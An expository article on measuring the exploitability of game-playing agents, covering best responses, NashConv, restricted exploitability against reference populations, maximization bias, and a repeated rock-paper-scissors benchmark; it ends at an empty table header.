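# Exploitability relative to a reference population of strategies

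## Best responses and why they are out of reach in large games

Exploitability measures how much a game-playing agent stands to lose to the opponent best suited to beating it. The idea comes from game theory, and artificial intelligence researchers use it to judge programs that play poker, Go and other competitive games. A computer can find the strongest opponent against an agent exactly in a small game but not in a large one. In large games, researchers often use a finite list of opponents, called a reference population, and take whichever does best against the agent. Several measures are based on this approach, and people easily confuse them with each other and with exploitability itself.

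### The measure on a small game

A strategy, or policy, specifies what a player does in every situation that can come up in a game. "Always play rock" is a strategy for rock-paper-scissors. A poker strategy is much longer, since it needs an action (or a probability for each action) for every combination of the player's own cards, the face-up cards and the betting so far. An agent counts as one strategy, however complicated it is inside.

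Give the winner of a round 1 point, take 1 from the loser, and score a tie as 0. The row player's payoffs are then:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A mixture is a probability distribution over strategies, from which the player draws one before play. Its payoff is the average payoff of the strategy drawn. If a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, then paper earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25 per round against this mixture, rock earns 0, and scissors loses 0.25.

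Paper is therefore the best response, the strategy that earns the most against this opponent. A mixture of strategies cannot earn more, because its payoff is an average of the payoffs of the strategies in it.

An agent's full exploitability is how much more a best response earns against it than a stated baseline. The usual baseline is the value of the game, the payoff that perfect play secures, which is 0 in rock-paper-scissors. Always-rock has an exploitability of 1, since paper beats it every round, and the rock-heavy mixture has an exploitability of 0.25. The uniform mixture, which plays each move one third of the time, has an exploitability of 0 because its wins and losses cancel on average whatever the opponent does.

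The two seats in poker are not equal, and nobody knows the exact value of the larger variants. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, avoid needing that value by having the players swap seats after each game. The value of a pair of games is then zero, and the agent's exploitability is the average of what a best response wins from the two seats.

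Regret, a related quantity, is how much a player in a particular match-up could gain by switching strategy while the others keep theirs. If both players always play rock, each earns 0 and could earn 1 with paper, so each has a regret of 1. If one always plays rock and the other always plays paper, the rock player loses 1 and could win 1 by switching to scissors, so the rock player's regret is 2 and the paper player's is 0. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which every player's regret is zero. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one, in which both players use the uniform mixture.

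NashConv adds up the regrets of all players:

NashConv = Σᵢ [ (the most player i could earn against the others' current strategies) − (what player i earns now) ]

NashConv is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. Both match-ups above, rock against rock and rock against paper, have a NashConv of 2. They agree because when one player's gain is the other's loss, the "earns now" terms cancel, leaving the sum of the two best-response payoffs, here 1 + 1. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that one can therefore compute NashConv without knowing the value of the game.

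Published exploitability figures for the same pair of strategies can differ by a factor of two, because papers define the term differently. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, use "exploitability" to mean NashConv when there are two players. Timbers and colleagues divide NashConv by the number of players, as does *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026).

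### What an equilibrium strategy guarantees

A game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs always add up to zero. Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum, and so is two-player poker if the house takes no cut. In a general-sum game the total can vary, so both players may gain or both may lose.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the opponent who earns the most also hurts the agent the most. An equilibrium strategy limits even that opponent to the value of the game, so it is safe against every opponent, including weak or unforeseen ones. Researchers therefore treat zero exploitability as the goal in such games.

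The guarantee sets a minimum expected result but doesn't indicate how much a strategy will win. The uniform mixture only ties on average with always-rock, even though always playing paper would win every round. Timbers and colleagues saw the same thing in Leduc poker, a simplified version with a six-card deck, where a near-equilibrium strategy won only about 30% of what was available against a weak trained agent.

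This guarantee no longer holds in general-sum games. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, give the standard example of two people who want to attend the same concert but disagree about which. If both choose Bach, the first gets 3 and the second 2; if both choose Stravinsky, the first gets 2 and the second 3; if they choose differently, both get 0. Both choosing Bach and both choosing Stravinsky are equilibria. But if the first player chooses Bach and the second chooses Stravinsky, they both get 0 even though each has played an equilibrium strategy.

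The game's third equilibrium, which is mixed, has the same problem. The first player picks Bach with probability 3/5 and the second with probability 2/5, and each expects 1.2. If the second player switches to always picking Stravinsky, the first player's expected payoff falls to 0.8, while the second player's stays at 1.2. The word "exploiter" also fits poorly here. If the first player always picks Bach, the second player's best response is to pick Bach too, which gives the first player the highest payoff in the game.

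In a game with more than two players, an equilibrium doesn't guarantee a player's payoff if two opponents both change their strategies, even when payoffs sum to zero. It only ensures that no player can gain by deviating alone.

### Ratings and cycles

When exploitability takes too much computation, one can instead rank agents by their results against each other, and for some games this works well. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, call a game transitive if every agent has a rating and the payoff between two agents is the difference of their ratings. If three agents are rated 5, 3 and 2, the first gains 2 against the second and 3 against the third. The Elo system used in chess is similar, but there the rating difference d sets the probability of winning, 1 / (1 + e^(−αd)) for some positive constant α. Under either model, one number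 per agent determines the order, and testing against any opponent yields the same ranking.

Rock-paper-scissors has no such rating, because rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock, so any rating that put one of them on top would get a match-up wrong. Games with cycles like this are called non-transitive. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part, and they note that few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic. Cycles are especially common in games where players move at the same time or hide information, as in poker.

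In a non-transitive game, the ranking of strategies depends on the opponents chosen. In rock-paper-scissors, rock ranks above paper against a field of scissors but below it against a field of paper. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, complain that much of the literature relies on such head-to-head results, with no agreement on which opponents to use. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* raises the related concern that testing against fixed opponents can reward a brittle agent that has learned their particular flaws but is itself exploitable.

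This holds for real poker programs. Johanson and colleagues computed the exploitability of seven entries in the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, in thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per game. The top-ranked program, Rockhopper, beat an entry called Hyperborean.IRO by about 3 units, with an error margin of 2, so the two looked nearly equal. But a best response would win 300 units from Rockhopper and 135 from Hyperborean.IRO. For comparison, an agent that folds every hand loses 750, and strong professionals aim to win about 50.

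The same competition also shows that exploitability is a limited guide to who wins. PULPO, exploitable for 399 units, won the event that rewarded taking the most money from the whole field. In games like chess, the measure can also be too coarse to be useful. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess agent that can be beaten by one clever line of play with an agent that always resigns. Both lose every game to their best response, so both are maximally exploitable. Rudolph and colleagues view the measure more favourably, at least for complex games with hidden information, where they say an agent with low exploitability tends to win reliably in practice, even if its exploitability is not zero.

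### The cost of an exact best response

Once the agent's strategy is fixed, finding a best response to it is a one-player problem. The standard method, which Johanson and colleagues lay out, walks through the game tree, the branching diagram of every possible sequence of moves and chance events. At each end point, the algorithm multiplies the payoff by the probability that chance events and the fixed agent's moves lead there. It then works backwards, adding up the values of the branches where chance or the agent moves and keeping the highest-valued branch where the exploiter moves. The value at the root is the best response's payoff.

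In games with hidden information, many different states can look identical to a player. A poker player, for example, cannot see the opponent's hand. A group of such states is called an information set, or decision point, and the exploiter has to choose one action for the whole group. The algorithm therefore sums each action's value over the group before it picks the maximum. It still has to visit every state once, since any branch it skips might contain the line of play that beats the agent.

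Exact best responses are quick to compute in small and medium-sized games. Timbers and colleagues report 30 microseconds for a best response in Leduc poker. Rudolph and colleagues released code that takes under two minutes on ordinary hardware for five games with millions of decision points, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden moves. Researchers still use exact computation where they can. *NashDreamer* (2026), a paper on a learning method for zero-sum games with hidden information, reports only NashConv values computed by a pass over the full game tree.

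Two-player ("heads-up") limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet, is roughly the largest game in which anyone has computed a best response. Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, counts 3.194 × 10¹⁴ decision points, or 1.380 × 10¹³ after merging hands that differ only by a swap of suits. The game has about 10¹⁸ full game states, and Johanson and colleagues estimate that simply visiting each one would take ten years at three billion states per second.

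They got the time down with four changes:

- They walked the much smaller tree of publicly visible events and reused the agent's probabilities across all the hands that fit each event, for an estimated 110-fold speedup.
- They ranked the possible hands at the end of a game instead of comparing every pair, which ran 7.7 times faster.
- They treated equivalent suits as one, which shrank the public tree 21.5 times.
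- They cut the rest into 24,570 independent pieces of about four and a half minutes each.

The total came to 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors. That is for one agent.

Such engineering is not enough for the no-limit game, in which a player may bet any whole number of dollars from a minimum up to everything they have. In the version the poker competition adopted in 2010, each player starts with $20,000, and Johanson counts 6.375 × 10¹⁶¹ decision points, or 2.755 × 10¹⁶⁰ after merging suits. If the work grew in proportion to the merged count, the 76 days would become about 10¹⁴⁷ times as long.

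Go is larger again, and Timbers and colleagues put its size at about 10¹⁷⁰. Strictly, this is the number of legal positions on the full 19 × 19 board, which Tromp and Farnebäck (2016) calculated exactly in *Combinatorics of Go*. The tree of move sequences is larger still, because many different sequences can lead to the same position.

### The empirical game as a substitute

One workaround is to train an exploiter, or search a few moves ahead for one, and treat whatever it wins as a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. Another is to shrink the game. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) describes how any game, however long, can be represented as a single table in which each row or column is a complete strategy and each cell holds the expected payoffs. This table is far too large to compute in large games. A player with only 50 decision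 points and two actions at each has 2⁵⁰ deterministic strategies, about 10¹⁵.

An empirical game includes only a finite set of the full game's strategies. The researcher chooses the set, simulates matches between its members, and records the average payoffs. With 50 strategies in a symmetric two-player game, that means a manageable 1,225 pairings of different strategies. The researcher can then analyze the small payoff table with the ordinary tools of game theory. Lanctot and colleagues note that in zero-sum games, the time to find an equilibrium grows only polynomially with the number of strategies. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for general-sum games.

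Wellman and colleagues list the ways such a table departs from the underlying game. The simulator may be an approximation, the payoffs carry sampling error, and the table covers only some of the possible strategies. Running more matches reduces the sampling error but does not account for strategies missing from the table.

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose the table contains only rock and paper. Paper beats rock and ties itself, so both players choosing paper is an equilibrium, and NashConv computed from the table is 0. In the full game, each player could gain 1 by switching to scissors, so NashConv is 2. Rock also looks dominated in the table, although it is the only strategy that beats scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues warn more generally that an agent that looks dominated may belong to a cycle that is only partly represented in the population.

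The problem also arises outside toy examples. In *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021) found that combinations of strategies with high regret in the true game can show low regret when researchers compute it only against strategies that their own training methods have produced. Restricted exploitability, the gain of the best opponent on a list, has the same weakness. Sampling error aside, it can equal full exploitability or fall below it, and the number alone does not show which.

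## Exploitability against a finite set of opponents

Let u(x, y) stand for the average payoff that strategy x earns against strategy y. The restricted exploitability of an agent π against a reference population P is what the best member of P earns against π, minus a baseline b:

restricted exploitability of π = (max over q in P of u(q, π)) − b

Full exploitability uses the same formula but takes the maximum over every strategy in the game. To find the restricted value, a researcher plays π against each member of P, averages the results for each opponent and keeps the highest average.

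Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, apply this measure to 1,000-round matches and call it "within-population exploitability". Their population consists of 43 programs from tournaments of the early 2000s, some deliberately weak. An agent that always plays rock scores 1,000, the maximum, because at least one of the 43 beats it in every round.

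### The baseline

Researchers use two main baselines. One is what the player on the exploiter's side earns before switching strategies. If both sides play π, this is π's payoff against itself, u(π, π). *Co-Learning Empirical Games and World Models* (Smith and Wellman, 2023) uses this baseline for each player and adds up the gains. The other baseline is the value of the game, which is the usual choice for full exploitability, as in *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2015).

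A two-player game is symmetric if both players have the same strategies and the payoffs do not depend on who sits in which seat. In a symmetric zero-sum game, both baselines are zero:

- Since the payoffs add up to zero and the seats are interchangeable, u(x, y) = −u(y, x). Putting π in both places gives u(π, π) = −u(π, π), and only zero equals its own negative.
- If perfect play secures v in one seat, it also secures v in the other. The two payoffs add up to zero, so v + v = 0 and v = 0.

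When the seats are unequal, the choice matters. Take a zero-sum game with these payoffs to the row player:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | 1 |
| **Bottom** | 2 | 0 |

The row player always does better with Top, and the column player always does better with Right, so the value is 1. Suppose the row player plays Bottom and the column player plays Left, which gives the row player 2. The best response to Left is Top, which earns the row player 3. That is 2 more than the value and 1 more than the current payoff. The best response to Bottom is Right, which holds the row player to 0. That is 1 less than the value and 2 less than the current payoff. The differences add up to 3 with either baseline, but the amount attributed to each player depends on which baseline is used.

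The value baseline therefore describes a strategy on its own, while the current-payoff baseline also depends on the other player's current strategy. A general-sum game need not have a single value. Having the players swap seats, as poker researchers do, makes a zero-sum game symmetric, so the choice of baseline no longer matters. Unless stated otherwise, the examples below use symmetric zero-sum games and a baseline of zero.

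*Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) defines "restricted exploitability" for a pair of strategies, one per player, as the sum of what the best population member earns in each seat. If both players use the same agent in a symmetric game, this sum is twice the exploitability defined here.

### What follows from the definition

Adding opponents to a population can raise an agent's restricted exploitability but never lower it, because the previous best opponent is still there. Always-rock scores 0 against a population of rock and scissors, and 1 once paper is added. An unchanged agent can therefore look worse over time because the population has grown, so scores from different populations are not comparable.

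Adding a copy of an existing opponent can change an agent's average payoff, but not its restricted exploitability. Against rock, paper and scissors, always-rock averages 0. Adding a second copy of scissors raises the average to 0.25, while restricted exploitability stays at 1. Balduzzi and colleagues call a member redundant if it behaves identically to a mixture of other members, and redundant members never change an agent's restricted exploitability.

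Restricted exploitability also never exceeds full exploitability, since a full search considers every member of P. The difference is the shortfall. *Virtual Double Oracle* splits full exploitability the same way, into what strategies in the population can gain and a non-negative remainder from strategies outside it.

This upper limit applies to true average payoffs, and noisy estimates can exceed it. A player who picks each move uniformly at random has a full exploitability of zero in repeated rock-paper-scissors. Yet Lanctot and colleagues measured 1.2 points for the tournament program that plays this way, and 9.31 for a uniform agent in a separate test. They attribute these results to taking the maximum over noisy estimates and to the programs' deterministic random number generators.

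Noise alone could account for the 1.2. A 1,000-round match against a uniform player has a standard deviation of about 26 points, so an average over 1,000 matches, the number run for each pair of programs, is typically off by about 0.8 points. The highest of 43 such averages will usually be 1 to 3 points above zero by chance. A researcher can remove this bias by choosing the best opponent on one batch of matches and scoring it on a fresh batch.

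An exploiter gains nothing by mixing members of P, since a mixture only earns an average of their payoffs. But the agent under test can greatly reduce its exploitability by mixing, as the uniform mixture does in rock-paper-scissors. In general, a mixture's exploitability is at most the weighted average of the exploitabilities of its strategies, because a single opponent has to face all of them and cannot do better against each one than the opponent best suited to it.

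An opponent that switches between members of the set during a match is a new strategy, not a mixture of them, and it can score more than any member. Suppose an agent plays rock for 500 rounds and then scissors for 500. Always-rock scores 500 points against it, always-paper 0 and always-scissors −500. An opponent that plays paper for the first half and rock for the second scores 1,000. Several of the 43 tournament programs do roughly this, switching among a fixed set of strategies according to which is doing best.

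Restricted exploitability can be negative if π is not in P. For example, always-paper scores −1 against a population containing only rock. A negative score means that π beats every member of P on average, but it does not bound what a strategy outside P could win against π. If π is in P, the score is at least zero, because π is one of the opponents and earns zero against itself. The score is also at least zero if π is a mixture of members, because the mixture earns zero against itself and its best member earns at least as much against it. Full exploitability is never negative, since the full set of strategies always includes π.

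### How close the population comes

Suppose that for every strategy in the game, some member of P earns within ε of what that strategy earns against π. Then the shortfall is at most ε, because some member earns at least a best response's payoff minus ε, and restricted exploitability is at least what that member earns.

If the condition holds for every agent under comparison, and agent A's restricted exploitability is more than ε above agent B's, then A's full exploitability is also higher than B's. This is because A's full exploitability is at least its restricted exploitability, and B's is at most ε above its restricted exploitability. If the difference in restricted exploitability is smaller than ε, either agent could be more exploitable.

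In what Balduzzi and colleagues call the disc game, a strategy is a point in a disc, here with a radius of 1. A player at (v₁, v₂) earns v₁w₂ − v₂w₁ against an opponent at (w₁, w₂). This equals the product of the two points' distances from the centre and the sine of the angle from the first to the second. The best response to any agent is therefore a point on the rim, a quarter-turn away, and it earns the agent's distance from the centre. An agent halfway to the rim has a full exploitability of 0.5, and an agent at the centre has 0.

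If n opponents are spaced equally around the rim, one of them always lies within 180/n degrees of the ideal position, so it earns at least cos(180°/n) times the agent's exploitability. This lower bound is 50% for three opponents, 87% for six, 97% for twelve and 99% for twenty-four.

With three opponents, the scores can rank agents in the wrong order. An agent at distance 0.9 scores only 0.45 if its best response falls midway between two opponents, while an agent at distance 0.5 scores the full 0.5 if its best response is one of the opponents. The second agent then looks more exploitable than the first, although it is much less exploitable. With twelve opponents, an agent's score is at most about 0.034 below its distance, so any larger difference between two scores ranks the agents correctly.

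Twelve opponents are enough here because the ideal exploiter only moves around a circle. Most games of interest allow far more variety. Lanctot and colleagues note that in repeated rock-paper-scissors, a player who remembers just the last ten rounds can face about 3.5 billion histories, and a strategy must specify a move for each.

It is also hard in practice to tell how close the best member comes to a best response. Doing so requires knowing what a best response earns, and researchers use a population to avoid computing that. Without that value, they can establish ε only when the game has a known structure, as the disc game does.

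### When the ranking is right anyway

A shortfall does no harm to a ranking if it is the same for every agent. This happens in a transitive game, where each strategy x has a rating f(x) and u(x, y) = f(x) − f(y):

- Full exploitability is the highest rating in the game minus f(π).
- Restricted exploitability is the highest rating in P minus f(π).
- The shortfall is the highest rating in the game minus the highest rating in P, and f(π) cancels out.

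Suppose the strongest possible strategy has a rating of 10 and the strongest member of the population has a rating of 7.

| Agent's rating | Full exploitability | Restricted exploitability | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | −1 | 3 |

The scores rank the agents correctly, but each is 3 too low. Only the strongest member of the population affects the scores, so that opponent alone would work as well as a list of a hundred. Wang, Ma and Wellman likewise note that performance within a limited set of strategies indicates performance in the whole game in transitive games, but not in games in general.

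Under the Elo model, the rating difference sets the probability of winning. The ranking is still correct, because a lower-rated agent always loses more often to the same opponent, but the shortfall is no longer constant. With α = 1 and the same ratings, the strongest member beats the agent rated 5 with probability 0.88 and the agent rated 3 with probability 0.98. The strongest possible strategy would beat them with probabilities of about 0.993 and 0.999, so the shortfall is 0.11 for the first agent and 0.02 for the second.

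### A missing opponent that reverses the ranking

Wang, Ma and Wellman constructed a small symmetric zero-sum game in which a limited set of strategies gives the wrong order. The payoffs to the row player are:

| | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| **a2** | 1 | 0 | −5 |
| **a3** | 2 | 5 | 0 |

An agent's score is the highest number in its column. If the population contains only a1 and a2, a1 scores 1 because a2 beats it by 1. Agent a2 scores 0 because a1 loses to it and a copy of a2 ties. By this measure, a2 is the better strategy and looks impossible to exploit.

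Now add a3, which earns 2 against a1 and 5 against a2:

| Agent | Score against {a1, a2} | Score against {a1, a2, a3} | Shortfall without a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **a2** | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The ranking reverses, and a2 is by far the more exploitable of the two. Since a1, a2 and a3 are the only strategies in the game, the new scores equal full exploitability.

The reversal can occur without a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors. Here a3 beats both of the others and a2 beats a1, so the three are clearly ordered, but the margins don't add up. Since a2 beats a1 by 1 and a3 beats a2 by 5, ratings would predict that a3 beats a1 by 6, but it wins by only 2. If we change that 2 to a 6, the game becomes transitive. The full exploitabilities are then 6 for a1 and 5 for a2, the shortfall is 5 for both, and the original ranking holds.

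More generally, a new opponent reverses this ranking whenever it earns more than 1 against a2 and more against a2 than against a1. Even a specialist that beats a2 and loses to everything else would have this effect.

Wang, Ma and Wellman use the game to question a common way of choosing a strategy from an empirical game. In the table without a3, a2 does better than a1 against either a1 or a2, so the only equilibrium is for both players to choose a2. In the full game, the two players' regrets add up to 4 if both play a1, 7 if one plays a1 and the other a2, and 10 if both play a2. Of the combinations available in the population, the smaller table's equilibrium therefore has the most regret in the full game. The combination with the least, called the minimum-regret constrained profile, is for both players to choose a1.

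A score of zero against a population means only that no member gains anything against the strategy being scored. Any population, however weak, has some mixture of its own members that scores zero against it. The game restricted to those members is also symmetric and zero-sum, so its value is zero, and no member gains anything against an equilibrium mixture. For example, if the population contains only rock, always playing rock scores zero, even though it loses to paper.

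Smith and Wellman report a zero of this kind. They compared two ways of training agents for a game in which players pick apples from a shared orchard. PSRO (policy-space response oracles) repeatedly adds approximate best responses to a growing population. Dyna-PSRO, their own variant, also learns to predict how the game will unfold. Dyna-PSRO reached zero regret, while PSRO got no lower than about 5.45. However, they computed regret only against strategies that the two methods had produced, so the zero does not show that Dyna-PSRO found an equilibrium of the orchard game. Smith and Wellman caution that such figures may mislead readers about how the methods compare.

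An extra check can show whether zero exploitability against the populations carries over to the full game. *Virtual Double Oracle* describes this check for two-player zero-sum games. After computing an equilibrium among the strategies in the populations, one calculates an exact best response to each player's equilibrium strategy from all strategies in the game. If neither player gains by switching to their best response, the equilibrium also holds in the full game. The check can't be done in games too large for exact best responses.

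The same paper reports another measure with a confusingly similar name, "restricted-NE exploitability" (NE stands for Nash equilibrium). It is the full exploitability of an equilibrium of the restricted game, so the agent comes from the population but the opponent can be any strategy. In the a1–a2 example, the equilibrium in which both players choose a2 has a restricted exploitability of zero but a restricted-NE exploitability of 5 per player.

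### Limits on the list, the class or the effort

There are three common ways to narrow the search for an exploiter. Researchers can test a finite list of opponents, allow any opponent of a certain type, or allow any opponent but stop searching after a set amount of computation. Apart from sampling error, all three give a lower bound on full exploitability, but they miss exploiters for different reasons.

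With a finite list of opponents, the calculation is simple, and two researchers who test the same agent against the same 43 programs should get the same score, apart from noise. The score is too low only if the list lacks an opponent that could exploit the agent more.

A class can contain infinitely many opponents. *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (2019) considers the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. A memory-one strategy depends only on the previous round, so it is fully defined by four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. The paper looks for the memory-one strategy that earns the most against a given set of opponents.

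Because the class is infinite, one cannot try every member. The payoff can also have several local peaks, so a search that only moves uphill may stop at one that isn't the highest. The paper gives a way to construct a finite list of candidates that includes every local peak, which can then be compared. Doing this analytically is feasible but demanding, and in practice the paper estimates the best responses numerically.

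Whether limiting the class reduces the exploiter's best payoff depends on the agent. If π is a memory-one strategy, its next move depends only on the last round, so an opponent with a longer memory gains no advantage in the long run and the shortfall is zero. If the exploiter faces one of several memory-one opponents without knowing which, a longer memory could help it identify the opponent, so the restriction may reduce its payoff. The inequalities from earlier in this section apply to classes as well as lists, because they require only that one set of strategies contains another.

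A researcher can instead limit the effort, training an exploiter for a while and reporting how much it wins, but then there is no fixed set of opponents. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024), a survey of PSRO and related methods, notes that a better training method makes the estimate of regret more accurate. The measured winnings can also change with the training time or the random starting point. More training may even produce a weaker exploiter, unless the researcher keeps the best one found.

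Effort also makes comparisons between agents harder to interpret. One agent may score lower than another because it has fewer weaknesses, or because its weaknesses take longer to find. Timbers and colleagues suggest treating the amount of training an exploit takes as a sign of the agent's strength. This is reasonable if likely opponents also have limited time and resources. It is less helpful against an opponent who has the resources to keep searching, or who can copy an exploit someone else has found.

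A trained exploiter may play imperfectly or prepare for the wrong opponent, and *Virtual Double Oracle* simulates each failure separately in small card games where exact best responses are available. To simulate imperfect play, it replaces the best response's move with a random legal move with a probability of 10% at each decision point. To simulate preparing for the wrong opponent, it uses an exact best response to a sample of ten strategies from the opponent's mixture instead of the mixture itself.

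Studies often combine these limits or use them side by side. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a benchmark for no-limit poker, includes both local best response, which looks only one action ahead, and an opponent trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). In addition to using their list of 43 programs, Lanctot and colleagues trained exploiters that could observe only the last one, three, five or ten rounds. If such an exploiter gains little, it may have needed a longer memory, more training or both.

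## What the restriction saves and how much it finds

Testing an agent against a population takes little compute because the opponents already exist. But the score may be wrong because of chance in the games or because the population lacks a strong exploiter.

### Counting the games

If the population has m opponents and the agent plays N games against each, the test takes m × N games. A payoff table for the whole population takes many more, because every member has to play every other. In a symmetric game there are m(m − 1)/2 such pairings, so the total grows roughly with the square of m. With 50 opponents and 1,000 games per pairing, testing one agent takes 50,000 games, while the full table takes 1,225,000.

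Scoring a single agent requires only the games it plays, not the full table. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) notes that the regret of a combination of strategies depends only on what each player could earn by switching strategy while the others keep theirs. For the same reason, adding an agent to a finished table takes one new row of m × N games.

Even so, the games can be expensive if a large language model chooses each move. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, compared 39 language models in ten games, including chess, poker and bargaining. A fixed number of matches for every pairing would have required 384,200 matches and cost $3.8 million. They played 147,015 matches for $1.4 million by giving fewer matches to pairs whose order was already clear. Poker accounted for almost three-quarters of the bill, at about $35 per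 100-hand match.

This shortcut works better for ranking models than for finding exploiters. Plomecka and colleagues decided which matches to skip by fitting one rating per model in each game, which assumes that the game is roughly transitive. Pairs far apart in rating received only about 15% of their full allotment of matches. If a weak model could beat one strong model, that pair would be in this group, so the result would rest on few matches.

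The alternative to a population is to train a new exploiter against each agent. *VGC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for competitive Pokémon battles, reports doing this for four agents. Each exploiter started as a copy of a program trained by imitation, and after 3 million training steps it won nearly every game. An exploiter trained against one agent may do poorly against the next, so a researcher has to repeat the training for each agent.

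A population also takes time to build if its members have to be trained. Suppose that training one opponent takes as long as playing a million games. Training a fresh exploiter for each of K agents then takes as long as K million games. Training a population of 50 takes as long as 50 million games, and testing each agent against it adds 50,000 more, so the population takes less time overall if there are at least 53 agents to test. If the opponents already exist, as old tournament entries do, the population saves time from the first agent.

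### Why the best opponent looks too strong

Suppose 50 opponents each have a 50% chance of winning any game against an agent, and each plays it 1,000 times. The standard error of each measured win rate, which is the typical size of its chance error, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. The researcher keeps the highest of the 50 win rates, which is usually too high by chance. On average, it is about 2.25 standard errors above the true rate, so the best-looking opponent appears to win about 53.6% of its games. With 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the agent's restricted exploitability comes out at about 0.07 instead of 0.

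The error grows with the number of opponents and shrinks with the number of games. If every opponent truly wins half its games, the highest result is too high by about this many percentage points on average:

| Games per opponent | 10 opponents | 50 opponents | 500 opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 7.7 | 11.2 | 15.2 |
| **1,000** | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| **10,000** | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

A larger population can therefore raise an agent's score without containing a better exploiter.

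The same problem arises whenever someone picks the best of several noisy averages. Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves that the expected value of the highest average is never below the best option's true mean, and is above it unless a truly best option is certain to have the highest average. He simulated 1,000 web advertisements, each with a true click rate of 50% and 100 visitors, and the highest average overestimated the best click rate by more than 15 percentage points.

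The error is largest when many opponents do about equally well against the agent, and it almost disappears when one does much better than the rest. The score is therefore fairly accurate for an agent with one glaring weakness but too high for an agent with none, and for the latter it is no longer a reliable lower bound on full exploitability.

Scoring the chosen exploiter on a fresh set of games removes this bias, because its luck in the first set doesn't carry over. The new average is an unbiased estimate of what that exploiter earns. Since it earns at most as much as the best one in the population, the lower bound holds again on average. A single result can still be too high by chance. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors, or 2.6 points in the example, gives a figure that exceeds the exploiter's true win rate only about 5% of the time.

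The new estimate can be too low, however, because the opponent chosen from the first set of games may not be the strongest. Suppose one of the 50 opponents truly wins 52% of its games and the others win 50%. With 1,000 games each, the strongest opponent has the highest average only about one time in five. The highest average is about 53.7%, 1.7 points too high, while scoring the chosen opponent on fresh games gives about 50.4%, 1.6 points too low. With 10,000 games each, the strongest opponent usually has the highest average, and both errors are small. Van Hasselt cites proofs that no method is unbiased in every case.

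Researchers can also make the estimate less variable without playing more games. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) describes a version in which the two sets swap roles and the researcher averages the two results, which leaves the estimate's average unchanged. None of these methods accounts for differences between training runs of the same learning method. To account for those, researchers resample over training seeds, the random starting points of the runs.

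### Forty-three rock-paper-scissors bots

The most detailed test of a reference population is the repeated rock-paper-scissors benchmark of Lanctot and colleagues. Its 43 bots come from two competitions run by Darse Billings. Entrants wrote 25 of them, and the other 18 are "seed" bots, most of them simple. An agent's total for a 1,000-round match lies between −1,000 and 1,000. In the competitions, the bots could use all the earlier moves of a match but received no other information about their opponent's identity.

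The bots vary widely in sophistication:

- Rockbot always plays rock, and r226bot plays scissors 60% of the time.
- Pibot plays a fixed sequence based on the digits of pi.
- Freqbot2 plays the move that beats its opponent's most frequent choice.
- Iocainebot, which won the first competition, keeps several predictions of its opponent's next move. It builds six counter-strategies from each one, to allow for an opponent that is also trying to outguess it, and plays whichever has done best so far.
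- Greenberg, which won the second competition, extends Iocainebot with more predictors.

Lanctot and colleagues score an agent in three ways. Population return is its average total against a bot drawn uniformly at random from the 43. Within-population exploitability is its restricted exploitability against the same 43. The aggregate score is the return minus the exploitability, which weights the two equally, though the game does not require this.

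Greenberg has the highest aggregate score, 284.50, which is its return of 288.15 minus its exploitability of 3.65. Iocainebot is second with 250.00. Halbot wins 212 points on average but places 15th with a score of 36, because it loses 176 to its worst opponent. Randbot, which plays the equilibrium strategy of choosing uniformly at random, has almost zero on both measures and comes 17th, ahead of most of the bots.

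### How learning agents scored

Lanctot and colleagues also scored agents that learn. The Q-learning agents estimated from experience how much each move is worth in each situation, and trained against copies of themselves. The regret minimizer tracks how well several simple rules would have done so far and favours the best. Chinchilla, a language model with no training on the game, predicted the opponent's next move from earlier moves, and the agent played the move that would beat the predicted one. PopRL trained a neural network by reinforcement learning against the 43 bots and a copy of itself.

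| Agent | Population return | Within-population exploitability | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|
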